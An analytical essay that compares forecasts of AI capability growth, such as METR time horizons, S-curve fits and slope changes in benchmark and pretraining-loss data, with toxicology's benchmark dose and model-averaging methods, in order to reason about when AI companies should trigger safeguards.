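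The data give some information about the curve's shape. The power law allowed for growth slower than exponential, but the fit gave no support for it. The saturating curve still fits because it can stay nearly straight through the whole record and level off afterwards, so a later plateau is harder to rule out than a gradual slowdown. The analyst also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The estimate of that date hardly moved from the analyst's initial assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it.

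METR staff objected in the comments. One pointed out that METR has data back to 2019, and guessed that only the linear curve and a slightly upward-bending power law would fit the whole period well. The analyst refitted all four curves to the full record, and their scores came even closer together, within about 3 points. However, the older models revealed a kink around mid-2024 that no single smooth curve captured well. The analyst hadn't fitted a line with a break in it, the shape that matches the kink best.

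The commenters also disputed the claim that METR overstates 80% horizons roughly tenfold. For the newest model in the data, METR's figure was 42 minutes and the analyst's was 5. The analyst had argued that METR's method gives the success rate for a task of average difficulty for its length, and that the rate for a random task is lower because hard tasks pull it down. METR staff answered that their curve already averages over easy and hard tasks, because they fit it to all the results at each length. The analyst accepted that point but stood by the low estimate. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that the analyst's model treats errors in estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty.

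This disagreement also affects dates. On the analyst's figures, requiring 80% success on a random task instead of an average one delays the one-month crossing by 20 months on the linear curve and 11 on the quadratic. The date for crossing a capability threshold defined by reliable performance is therefore uncertain because of this disagreement as well as the shape of the curve.

### An S-curve that had already turned

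Ge and colleagues fit an S-curve directly to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Their equation is

h = γ × σ(δ₁ × date + δ₂)

where γ is the ceiling. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, and slows from then on. They put the inflection on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared. METR had argued that any such point lay far in the future.

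The case for the S-curve rests partly on its closer fit, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340 for METR's exponential. But these errors are in the horizon itself, apparently in minutes, while METR fits the horizon's logarithm. Measuring error this way gives nearly all the weight to the newest models. GPT-5 had a horizon of 137 minutes, so a curve that is 10% off misses by 13.7 minutes and adds 188 to the sum of squared errors. Suppose GPT-2's horizon was 3 seconds. A curve that put it at 30 seconds would be wrong by a factor of ten, but it would miss by less than half a minute and add only 0.2.

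The fit therefore depends mostly on the few models released since late 2024. Their horizons rose in a nearly straight line over that short period, and the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight too. The comparison also favours the S-curve because Ge and colleagues chose its parameters to minimise the same error they use to compare the curves, while METR chose its own curve's parameters to minimise a different one. Ge and colleagues calculate the error on the models used for fitting, so it is a poor guide to how well either curve predicts new ones. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and offer the S-curve as a plausible alternative rather than a refutation.

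Later measurements are strong evidence against this S-curve. The curve puts the inflection in June 2025, when the horizon would be at half its ceiling. GPT-5 came out two months later with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and the curve's typical error is about 5 minutes, so the ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours. Eleven days after the date on the paper, METR published an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Even the bottom of Cotra's 95% interval, 5.3 hours, is above that ceiling.

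Ge and colleagues also propose modeling the horizon as the product of two S-curves, one for the base model (the system before developers train it to reason) and one for reasoning. They prove that if k technologies multiply together and each follows its own S-curve, the product at first grows roughly as e^(kx), where x is time. The growth rate k falls by one each time a technology levels off, and growth stops after the last one does. A long run of apparently exponential progress could therefore consist of separate advances that each level off, and it would continue only if new ones kept arriving.

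In one fit, base capabilities passed their inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its own in June 2026. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off. Starting from GPT-5, METR's long-run doubling time of seven months gives a time horizon of roughly 7 hours by then. Opus 4.6 probably exceeded that in February, so the forecast was already too low before the two curves were due to separate.

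In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer tasks and found some capabilities still growing exponentially. Those capabilities showed no plateau four months after the predicted turn, but four months is only about one doubling at the recent pace, and a later plateau remains possible. An S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours would so far look much like an exponential.

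The same update found much weaker performance on tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. An exponential trend on tasks that a computer can check is therefore weak evidence about research that depends on choosing the right question. Horizon length also varies between fields. An earlier METR study found similar horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight.

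The three rising curves in the LessWrong reanalysis fared better, but the new data have not separated them. At the linear curve's doubling time, the horizon would grow from 5 hours to about 7.5 by Opus 4.6's release. The measured horizon of 12 hours suggests faster growth, but its interval, 5.3 to 66 hours, also includes 7.5. The linear curve reaches 16 hours around July 2026. METR had already warned in May, when it added Claude Mythos Preview, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so the old tasks stopped being useful just as the curves began to diverge. A toxicologist in this position could test another dose, but METR had to create longer tasks and measure how long people take to complete them.

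### Changes of slope

Two straight lines joined at a break may describe the record better than a smooth curve. In January 2026 METR (2026) adopted a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the new figures, estimates that horizons are growing about tenfold a year (doubling about every 3.6 months), compared with about threefold before 2024 (doubling about every 7.6 months). It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power.

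Cotra faced this choice when forecasting in January 2026. The long-run trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, while doubling every 4 months would have given about 48. Cotra chose a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of 40, which was still below the faster trend. By March, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative.

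The ECI, a combined benchmark score published by the research group Epoch AI, also has a break. Epoch found that the best available models' scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist then separated the scores by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's scores began rising faster in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025, also by a factor of about two.

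This matters for the shape of the curve because the frontier consists of whichever company's models are ahead. As nostalgebraist points out, the frontier is not advancing four times as fast as before 2024. Anthropic caught up with OpenAI and took the lead. One doubling of pace at each company suggests less dramatic growth than two successive doublings on a single curve, which would suggest superexponential growth.

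METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the later break with access to internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the assessment and gives March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline for the estimated doubling of pace. Outsiders can't do much to narrow the wide interval around that estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public report relies mainly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

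The same data points are also consistent with a smaller change of slope. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous commenter redrew METR's graph and found that a one-off jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, matched the data quite well. METR had argued against a jump alone, but not against this combination. The steeper line on METR's graph rises by 29 points a year. If the earlier rate was 13.6 points a year, which Anthropic once fitted to its own models, dprkay's line rises by about 22. After a year, the two forecasts would differ by about 7 points, or roughly six months of progress at the earlier rate.

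Neither version allows for the slope to keep changing. Cotra considers what would happen if the acceleration compounded, with better AI speeding up the research that produces the next AI. A naive extrapolation on that basis reaches superintelligence within a year. One recent change in slope can't show whether the pace has settled at a new level or is still increasing.

The most abrupt break is in OpenAI's pretraining loss. Cotra and Denain fitted two joined straight lines to the losses of models released since GPT-3.5, and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since. Loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about 2.7 years at the earlier rate and in under five months at the later one.

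The new slope is uncertain because it rests on less than a year of releases. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR puts the speed-up at between four and ten times, depending on how it fits the trend. If the old slope stays at 0.022, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about eight months with a fourfold speed-up and in a little over three months with a tenfold one. A company that needs six months to build safeguards would be ready in time for the fourfold speed-up but not the tenfold one.

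The old slope is not very reliable either. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, which came out about a year later at most. The single line before February 2026 therefore averages that steep fall and the long flat stretch that followed it. The 2026 acceleration would be far larger if measured against only the flat stretch, and much smaller if measured against only the earlier fall.

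Part of the flat stretch could come from how OpenAI measures loss. Mowshowitz relays a concern that the figures may not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how the models divide text into tokens. The newer method usually produces fewer, longer tokens, which raises the loss per token. Without a correction, the graph would understate progress at that point and make the later fall look more exceptional. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the curve's shape is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test text is a small sample.

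Whether the new slope will last depends partly on its cause. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that delayed improvements in pretraining may have arrived all at once, which would make the recent fall a poor guide to the next one.

### Measures that disagree

These breaks differ in both date and size:

| Measure | When the slope changed | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon | around 2024 | from about 3-fold to 10-fold growth a year |
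| ECI, best models overall | mid-to-late 2024 | about 2 times |
| Anthropic's version of the ECI, its own models | October 2025 | about 2 times (1.3 to 3) |
| Pretraining loss, OpenAI's models | February 2026 | about 7 times (4 to 10) |

The measures diverge most in early 2026. OpenAI's loss began falling much faster, but neither the ECI nor the METR Capability Index (MCI), METR's combined score, changed slope. If lower loss makes models more capable, a sevenfold acceleration should show up in both scores.

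On 5 December 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggested an explanation, which Techkoll summarises. They think models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, the text a model writes while working on a problem. A model that gets more out of a long chain of reasoning can score better on benchmarks with almost the same pretraining loss. Models can use output tokens flexibly in the ECI and the MCI, so both scores reflect this skill, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. If OpenAI's models improved mainly at using tokens before 2026 and mainly in pretraining afterwards, the combined scores could have kept rising steadily.

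That account requires one kind of progress to slow as the other speeds up. Suppose the index rises by 14 points a year, with 1 point from lower loss and 13 from better use of tokens. If loss then falls seven times as fast, and each unit of reduction adds as many points as before, lower loss contributes 7 points a year. The total stays at 14 only if the contribution from tokens drops from 13 to 7. That could happen, but it would be a coincidence. METR presents the explanation as a hypothesis, in a note that has had less review than its research reports.

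Independent evidence supports the idea that capability can rise without a fall in loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same pretraining loss, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as they did among the best open models generally, with an interval of 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or other text.

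Ivanov's figure is harder to reconcile with the other half of METR's explanation. If half of OpenAI's progress had also come from lower loss, a sevenfold acceleration in loss would have produced a large jump in the ECI. METR's explanation works only if lower loss contributed very little at OpenAI before 2026. The long flat stretch in OpenAI's record suggests that its contribution was indeed small, and Ivanov cautions that the result for open models may not apply to the leading closed ones.

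Anthropic's figures don't settle the question. After Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, METR compared it with OpenAI's. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than in OpenAI's, perhaps partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

A forecaster's choice of measure can therefore determine the shape of the curve before any fitting. A company that had scheduled its safeguards by OpenAI's loss would have brought them forward sharply after February 2026, but would have seen no reason to change its plans if it had used the ECI for the whole industry.

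## Lower confidence bounds and the edge of the data

Toxicologists who disagree about a curve's shape can still agree fairly well about what happens near the doses they tested, and the benchmark dose method uses this agreement.

Before this method existed, regulators started from the highest tested dose at which a study had found no significant harm. That rewarded weak studies, because studies with few animals often miss real effects. EPA notes that if none of 10 animals falls ill, the true rate of illness could still be as high as 31%. With 50 animals, the limit drops to 7%. Likewise, an AI model that fails a dangerous task ten times in a row might still succeed on almost a third of attempts. Simulations and reanalyses of old studies suggest that the doses regulators treated as harmless typically harmed about 5–20% of animals. The statistician Kenny Crump proposed the benchmark dose as an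 alternative in 1984.

### From a benchmark response to a point of departure

Assessors begin by choosing a benchmark response (BMR), a small, fixed increase in harm near the low end of what the study can observe. They usually express it as extra risk:

extra risk at dose d = [P(d) − P(0)] / [1 − P(0)]

P(d) is the share of animals that fall ill at dose d, and P(0) is the share without exposure. Dividing by 1 − P(0) expresses the increase as a share of the animals that would have stayed healthy without exposure. If 2% of unexposed animals fall ill, an extra risk of 10% means that 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98, or 11.8%, of exposed animals fall ill.

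EPA asks assessors to report the result for 10% extra risk so that people can compare chemicals, but it doesn't make 10% the default for setting limits. Studies of fetal development can usually support a BMR of 5%, and studies of people often use 1%. For a change that precedes disease, the BMR can be higher than 10%.

The dose at which the fitted curve reaches the BMR is the benchmark dose (BMD). The BMDL is the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for that dose. Assessors use a one-sided interval because they are guarding specifically against overestimating the BMD. The BMDL usually serves as the point of departure, where regulators stop relying on the curve and start applying a rule. A more precise experiment narrows the interval and raises the BMDL, which gives companies a reason to run better studies.

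One of EPA's worked examples uses these data:

| Dose | Animals | Number affected | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| 8 | 50 | 6 | 12% |
| 21 | 49 | 15 | 31% |
| 60 | 45 | 20 | 44% |

With a BMR of 10% extra risk, the BMD is the dose at which 11.8% of animals fall ill. That is almost exactly the share at dose 8, so the BMD should be close to 8.

EPA fits seven standard models. Three of them (the multistage, gamma and Weibull) turn out to give the same curve:

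extra risk = 1 − e^(−0.0114 × d)

On this curve, extra risk reaches 10% at a dose of d = −ln(0.9)/0.0114, or 9.2. (The guidance prints the slope as 0.110, but that would put the BMD below 1.) On the log-logistic curve, extra risk is about d/(d + 66), which reaches 10% at a dose of 7.3. A third curve, the log-probit, reaches 10% at 6.4.

EPA discards the two remaining models, the logistic and the probit, because they fit badly. Their p-values are 0.015 and 0.020, below EPA's cut-off of 0.1, and both predict far too few sick animals at dose 21.

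The software finds the BMDL for each remaining curve by trying doses below the best estimate and refitting the rest of the curve each time. It stops when the log-likelihood has fallen by about 1.35, where the data are about a quarter as probable as under the best fit.

| Curve | p-value | AIC | BMD | BMDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic | 0.62 | 173.6 | 7.3 | 5.2 |
| Multistage, gamma and Weibull | 0.32 | 174.9 | 9.2 | 6.9 |
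| Log-probit | 0.45 | 175.3 | 6.4 | 1.7 |

The BMDs differ by less than half, but the BMDLs differ fourfold. Each BMDL assumes that its own curve is correct.

### Choosing among curves that fit

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) in the table weighs a curve's fit against its complexity:

AIC = 2k − 2L

Here k is the number of fitted parameters and L is the log-likelihood, which is higher when the curve makes the data more probable. A lower AIC is better. The log-probit curve fits the data slightly better than the log-logistic, but it has three free parameters instead of two, and the penalty for the third outweighs the improvement in fit. The third parameter probably also explains the log-probit's low BMDL, since it lets the curve rise steeply just above zero.

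Under EPA's 2012 guidance, if the BMDLs are "sufficiently close (given the needs of the assessment)", assessors may use the one from the curve with the lowest AIC. If they aren't close, the choice of curve is affecting the answer, and assessors may use the lowest BMDL as a reasonable conservative estimate. *Continuous Models*, a set of training slides by Davis, Gift and Zhao, calls this the "lowest reasonable BMDL", which leaves room to reject an implausibly low one.

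The guidance doesn't define "close". The usual figure of threefold comes from EPA's software, where it is a default that reflects the agency's general practice. Users can change it to anything from 0, which always selects the lowest BMDL, to 10,000, which almost always selects the curve with the lowest AIC. One passage in the software's manual, EPA's *Model Recommendations and Decision Logic*, reverses the rule, choosing the lowest BMDL when the values are close and the lowest AIC when they are far apart. A later passage agrees with the 2012 guidance. The reversed rule would also defeat the purpose, because assessors would rely on a single best-fitting curve when the curves disagree most.

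In the worked example, the highest BMDL is about four times the lowest, so EPA chooses 1.7. If the values had been close, it would have chosen 5.2, from the log-logistic curve.

The lowest BMDL sets the point of departure, however little confidence anyone has in its curve. By a standard conversion, the AIC gap of 1.7 makes the log-probit curve a bit less than half as well supported as the log-logistic. The log-probit curve would still have set the point of departure if it had been a tenth as well supported, provided that it passed the test of fit. The result also depends on how many curves the analyst tries, because adding a curve can lower the minimum BMDL but never raise it.

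Another problem with the cut-off is that a small change in one curve's bound can greatly change the point of departure. If the log-probit BMDL had been 2.4, the highest value, 6.9, would be 2.9 times that, and EPA would use 5.2. If it had been 2.2, the ratio would be 3.1, and EPA would use 2.2, which is less than half of 5.2.

EPA acknowledges that its criteria for choosing among well-fitting curves are "necessarily somewhat arbitrary". The rule's main merits are that two assessors with the same curves will get the same answer, and that when nobody has a good reason to prefer one curve, any error is likely to be on the side of protecting people. Averaging the curves, weighting each by how well the data support it, would address the objection about confidence more directly, but in 2012 EPA thought it needed clearer guidance before recommending this.

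### What regulators do with the bound

In the worked example, the extra risk at the BMDL could be as high as 10%, so it isn't a safe dose. For most harms other than cancer, regulators divide the BMDL by uncertainty factors, usually 3 or 10 each. One factor allows for people being more sensitive than the test animals, and another for some people being more sensitive than others. Regulators add more factors if the study was short or the evidence has gaps. Dividing the point of departure of 1.7 by two factors of 10 gives a reference dose of 0.017, a daily intake that EPA would expect to carry no appreciable risk over a lifetime.

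The division makes it unnecessary to estimate the lower part of the curve, such as the risk at a dose of 0.017. An ordinary animal study could not check that estimate. For many carcinogens, however, EPA does estimate risks at low doses, by drawing a straight line down from the point of departure.

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) prefers another method for genotoxic carcinogens, which cause cancer by damaging DNA. In principle a single mutation could start a tumour, so EFSA doesn't assume that any dose is harmless, and a reference dose would wrongly suggest one. A numerical estimate of the risk at low doses would depend mainly on the choice of curve. EFSA instead calculates a margin of exposure:

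margin of exposure = BMDL / actual human exposure

If people take in 0.0005 units a day of the chemical in the example, the margin is 1.7/0.0005, or 3,400. In 2005 EFSA's scientific committee concluded that a margin of at least 10,000 would be of low concern if the BMDL is for 10% extra risk in animals. That figure multiplies the usual factor of 100, for differences between species and among people, by another 100. The second 100 allows for differences in how well people repair DNA and for the unknown shape of the curve below the BMDL. The committee made the benchmark dose its preferred starting point for these margins in *Use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment*.

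With a margin of 3,400, the chemical would deserve EFSA's attention before one with a margin of 50,000, but EFSA could not work out from the margin how many people will get cancer. That number depends on how risk falls below the BMDL, which EFSA does not have to decide to set priorities. At a margin of exactly 10,000, the extra risk would be at most 1 in 100,000 if risk falls in a straight line, and at most 1 in a billion if it falls with the square of the dose.

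### The rule applied to crossing dates

A forecaster can try EPA's rule on AI by treating the time until a crossing as the dose. The benchmark response is then a capability level, such as a time horizon of one month, and the BMDL is the earliest date in the forecast's interval. For the three rising curves in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, the earliest dates for the one-month horizon are:

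| Curve | Earliest date | Months from February 2026 | Months from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | March 2027 | 13 | 3 |
| Power law | May 2027 | 15 | 5 |
| Linear | March 2028 | 25 | 15 |
| Longest time divided by shortest | | 1.9 | 5 |

These dates are slightly more cautious than EPA's method requires, because they come from two-sided 95% intervals. One-sided limits would give dates roughly a month later.

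In February 2026, two months after the release of the newest model in the data, the longest time was 1.9 times the shortest. That is within threefold, so the rule is to use the best-fitting curve. The power law seems to have scored best on the analyst's scores, which serve much the same purpose as AIC, so the rule gives May 2027.

But the scores were practically tied. If the linear curve had come out slightly ahead, the rule would have given March 2028, ten months later. Toxicologists can tolerate a threefold disagreement because they then divide by 100 or more. A company that schedules its safeguards by a crossing date doesn't have that margin, so it needs a stricter test of whether the curves' results are close.

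The rule's result also changes as time passes. Both the longest and the shortest waits shrink by a month every month, so their ratio rises. It reached 3 in September 2026, when the waits were 18 and 6 months. After that, the rule selects the earliest date, March 2027, even though the data and fitted curves haven't changed. This doesn't happen with chemicals because doses are measured from a fixed zero, while waits are measured from the current date.

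A better test would compare the gap between dates, in months, with the time a company has to react. EPA's phrase about the needs of the assessment allows this. A company that needs a year to build safeguards would have to start in March 2026 under the quadratic curve, May 2026 under the power law and March 2027 under the linear one. If it reviews its plans every six months, the two-month gap between the first two dates hardly matters, but the one-year gap between the quadratic and linear dates does. The company should then base its plans on the earlier date.

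The analyst's remaining curve, which saturates, fits about as well as the others but almost never reaches a one-month horizon. If "never" counts as an infinitely long wait, the curves are no longer within threefold of each other and the rule switches to the earliest date. Evidence that capability might level off below the threshold would therefore have made the company act sooner. For a forecaster in February 2026, the date would have moved from May 2027 to March 2027, and if the linear curve had been the best fit, it would have moved a full year earlier.

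EPA's software would avoid this odd result by classing the saturating curve as "unusable", since it has no BMDL, and choosing among the other three. That makes sense for animal data, because a curve that never reaches 10% extra risk contradicts an experiment in which 31% of animals fall ill at dose 21. The saturating curve, however, is consistent with the AI data, in which no model has yet come near a one-month horizon. Dropping it does no harm if the aim is to find the earliest plausible date, but a company weighing the burden of unnecessary safeguards would want to keep it.

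A more basic problem is that the forecast extends far beyond the data. The best model in the reanalysis had a horizon of about 5 hours, and a calendar month is about 150 times longer. EPA advises against fitting a benchmark dose when the observed responses are so far from the BMR that the extrapolation becomes too uncertain. Its software also classes a result as "questionable" if the BMD is more than ten times below the lowest dose tested. In the worked example, the BMD was right next to a tested dose, and the three curves gave similar estimates of it. But a lower bound on a date far beyond the data depends heavily on which curve the forecaster fitted.

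### A measurable trigger with a fixed margin

A company that stayed near the data, as toxicologists do, would have to give up forecasting the crossing date. It could instead set its trigger at a capability that testers can already measure, a fixed factor below the level it considers dangerous. When a model reached the trigger, the company would begin work on safeguards, regardless of forecasts. Anthropic's first policy, with its sixfold margin in effective compute, worked similarly.

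The choice of curve still matters here, but less. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that one correction might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Even a 60% cut is only about 1.3 doublings, which at a doubling time of 4 months shifts the date a model reaches the trigger by a little over 5 months. By comparison, the earliest and latest bounds for a one-month horizon are a year apart.

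For a trigger of this kind, the cautious approach is to use the upper end of the interval for a model's capability. A company with a 40-hour trigger would have started building safeguards in February 2026 if it had used the upper end for Claude Opus 4.6, 66 hours, but would have waited if it had used the best estimate, 12 hours.

The interval was so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. Understanding AI explains that METR can put an upper limit on a model's ability only if its tests include tasks the model can't do. Most of the original tasks took people 8 hours or less, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set as nearly saturated. Toxicologists have the same difficulty when every group of exposed animals responds about equally. The BMD could then be just below the lowest dose or orders of magnitude lower, and EPA prefers to resolve this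 by testing the missing doses.

EPA also cites a simulation of fetal development studies in which confidence intervals were narrowest when two doses caused visible harm and one of them produced a response near the BMR. With doses placed that way, increasing the number of litters from 10 to 20 barely changed the intervals. If AI tests behave similarly, METR would learn more about a 40-hour trigger from a few good tasks of about that length than from many more short ones.

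The margin could be set using separate factors, as it is in toxicology. Suppose a company believes that danger begins at a horizon of 2,000 hours, or one working year, and that testing and building safeguards will together take a year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on METR's November update, gives a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons would grow about tenfold in a year, so the company would need a factor of 10 for growth.

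A forecast that triggers safeguards also needs a factor for differences between tasks, much as toxicologists need one for differences between people. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found that tasks of the same length vary greatly in how hard they are for AI. A task one standard deviation easier than average for its length is about as easy as an average task 4.7 times shorter. A model with a horizon of 400 hours might therefore manage a fair number of 2,000-hour tasks, which justifies a factor of about 5.

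Together the two factors make a margin of 50 and put the trigger at 2,000/50, or 40 hours. According to Faisal, the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, so the company should already be building its safeguards.

Adding a third factor of 5 for measurement error would put the trigger at 8 hours, which Opus 4.6 probably passed in February 2026. Each factor allows for a problem that may not occur, so the more factors a company multiplies together, the less likely it is to need them all. A company that uses the upper end of each model's interval has already allowed for measurement error and should leave out the third factor.

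An AI margin shrinks as models improve, whereas a chemical's margin of exposure stays the same until people's exposure changes. At the current pace, a fiftyfold AI margin lasts about 20 months. If safeguards take much longer than a year to build, the factor for growth again depends on the shape of the curve.

The company's starting point is also weaker than a toxicologist's. A BMDL comes from doses that made animals ill, and regulators move down from there towards doses that should be safer. In this example, the company started from a guess that danger begins at 2,000 hours. If danger really begins at 500 hours, the same margin puts the trigger at 10 hours, and the company is already late in applying its safeguards.

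To follow the original method more closely, a company would have to measure a harmful response. A score on a general capability index would not be suitable, because nobody has established how many points amount to harm. EPA similarly prefers to base the BMR for a continuous measure, such as body weight, on the smallest change that experts consider biologically significant. Testers could instead count how often AI models complete a simulated cyberattack, and set the BMR at a 10% success rate. If an attack has four independent stages, a model with a 56% chance of passing each one will complete about 10% of attacks, so testers could observe that rate without waiting for a model that nearly always succeeds.

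The dose would then be the model's general capability. A curve fitted to models on both sides of the 10% mark would give a BMD and a BMDL within the range of the data. The company could set its trigger a fixed margin below the BMDL. Part of that margin would have to cover the difference between a simulated network and a real one, just as toxicologists allow for the difference between animals and people.

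## Averaging over several curves

In EPA's worked example, the log-probit curve set the point of departure even though the data supported it less than half as well as the leading curve. Averaging uses every curve and gives more weight to those the data support better. It also avoids the sudden jumps that EPA's threefold cut-off can cause, because a small change in one curve's bound changes the average only slightly.

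### Weights from goodness of fit

The most common weights come from the AIC. The weight of curve i is

wᵢ = exp(−AICᵢ/2) / Σ exp(−AICₖ/2)

The sum covers all the curves, so the weights add up to 1. A curve with an AIC 2 points above another's gets 37% as much weight, and one 10 points above gets less than 1% as much. For the curves in EPA's example, the weights are:

| Curve | AIC | Weight | BMDL |
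|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic | 173.6 | 0.51 | 5.2 |
| Multistage, gamma and Weibull (one curve) | 174.9 | 0.27 | 6.9 |
| Log-probit | 175.3 | 0.22 | 1.7 |

The simplest method is to average the BMDLs:

0.51 × 5.2 + 0.27 × 6.9 + 0.22 × 1.7 = 4.9

EPA's rule gave 1.7. If the log-probit BMDL were 2.4 instead of 2.2, the average would rise by 0.04, while EPA's choice would jump from 2.2 to 5.2.

The weights depend on how heavily the formula penalises extra parameters. EPA's *Background and Support Materials for Peer Consultation Webinar Workshop on Model Averaging* (2015), which is discussion material and not agency policy, uses the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) instead:

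BIC = k × ln N − 2L

Here N is the number of animals, and k and L mean the same as in the AIC. With the 194 animals in the example, each parameter adds a penalty of 5.3 points instead of 2. The log-probit curve has one more parameter than the others, so its weight falls from 22% to 5%, and the average BMDL rises from 4.9 to 5.6. EPA found no clear agreement among statisticians that either criterion is better.

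An average of 95% bounds isn't necessarily a 95% bound. The method that EFSA recommended in 2017 therefore averages the curves before calculating a bound. At each of many doses, the software takes a weighted average of the fitted curves' predicted responses. It finds the dose at which this average curve reaches 10% extra risk. Then it generates many artificial datasets from the average curve and repeats the whole analysis on each. The BMDL is the 5th percentile of the resulting benchmark doses.

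EFSA demonstrated the method on a two-year study of thyroid damage in 200 rats. The log-probit and log-logistic curves together got 81% of the weight, and their individual BMDLs were 1.98 and 1.84. The averaged BMDL was 1.5, lower than either, which EFSA attributed to the small influence of the other five curves. EFSA allowed assessors without the software to use a simpler method, taking the lowest BMDL among curves within 2 AIC points of the best. EFSA expected this to give a lower, more cautious estimate than averaging, but in its own example the

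result was higher, at 1.8.

### Weights that include prior belief

Bayesian averaging starts with a probability for each curve before anyone looks at the data, and then updates it:

P(Mᵢ | data) = P(Mᵢ) × P(data | Mᵢ) / Σ P(Mₖ) × P(data | Mₖ)

P(Mᵢ) is the prior probability of curve i. P(data | Mᵢ) is its marginal likelihood:

P(data | Mᵢ) = ∫ P(data | θ, Mᵢ) × P(θ | Mᵢ) dθ

The marginal likelihood is the probability of the data under the curve, averaged over all values of the curve's parameters θ, with more weight on the values that seemed plausible beforehand. The AIC uses only the best-fitting values. A very flexible curve can fit the data closely at its best values and still have a low marginal likelihood, because most of its other values fit badly. The BIC formula above is a quick approximation to this calculation.

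Each curve also yields a full probability distribution for the benchmark dose. The averaged distribution is

P(BMD < d) = Σ wᵢ × Pᵢ(BMD < d)

and the BMDL is the dose d at which this probability equals 5%.

This can give a different answer from averaging the bounds. Suppose each curve in EPA's example gives a bell-shaped distribution for the logarithm of the benchmark dose, centred on its best estimate and with a 5% chance of a value below its BMDL. Averaging these distributions with the AIC weights from the table gives a 5% chance of a benchmark dose below about 3.5. Nearly all of that 5% comes from the log-probit curve, which has a weight of 22% and gives a probability of about 23% to doses below 3.5. A curve with modest weight can therefore lower the bound a lot if it allows for much lower doses, although here the bound stays above the log-probit curve's own BMDL of 1.7.

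### EFSA's two revisions and a Dutch objection

In 2009 EFSA recommended using the lowest BMDL. By 2017 it preferred averaging, reasoning that the second- or third-best curve could well be closer to the truth than the best one. *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022) moved EFSA to Bayesian averaging so that later assessments could build on earlier ones, since the results of one study can supply the prior for the next. A Bayesian interval also has the meaning many readers already assume, that there is a 5% probability that the benchmark dose is below the BMDL.

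The new guidance gives eight curve shapes for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an animal falls ill. It also gives eight for measurements such as body weight, each combined with either of two assumptions about how individual animals vary, which makes 16 models. By default, every model has the same prior probability.

More and colleagues reanalysed the thyroid data with the new method and got a BMDL of about 2.15, compared with 1.5 in 2017. The inverse exponential curve, which was not among the seven curves averaged in 2017, received 40% of the weight. Part of the change may therefore come from the wider choice of curves rather than the switch to Bayesian statistics.

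RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, accepted Bayesian averaging but objected to some of the models that EFSA included. RIVM develops PROAST, the software that EFSA's Bayesian tool replaced. In June 2023, RIVM began a formal procedure for scientific disagreements between EU and national bodies, and EFSA (2023) recorded both sides' arguments in the minutes of a meeting that December.

RIVM argued that doses and biological responses should be compared as ratios. An increase from 1 mg to 2 mg is toxicologically like one from 10 mg to 20 mg, not 11 mg to 12 mg. Half of EFSA's 16 models assume that animals vary by fixed amounts, and the other half assume that they vary in proportion. RIVM considered it inappropriate to average across the two groups. It also wanted each parameter to mean the same thing in every model, and it preferred a few models that toxicologists could interpret to a larger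 set that they could not.

RIVM gave an example in which changing the unit of measurement from centimetres to millimetres altered one model's benchmark doses by up to a factor of 50, although a change of units should make no difference. The averaged result stayed the same. This partly supports both sides, because one model was unreliable but averaging kept its error from affecting the result.

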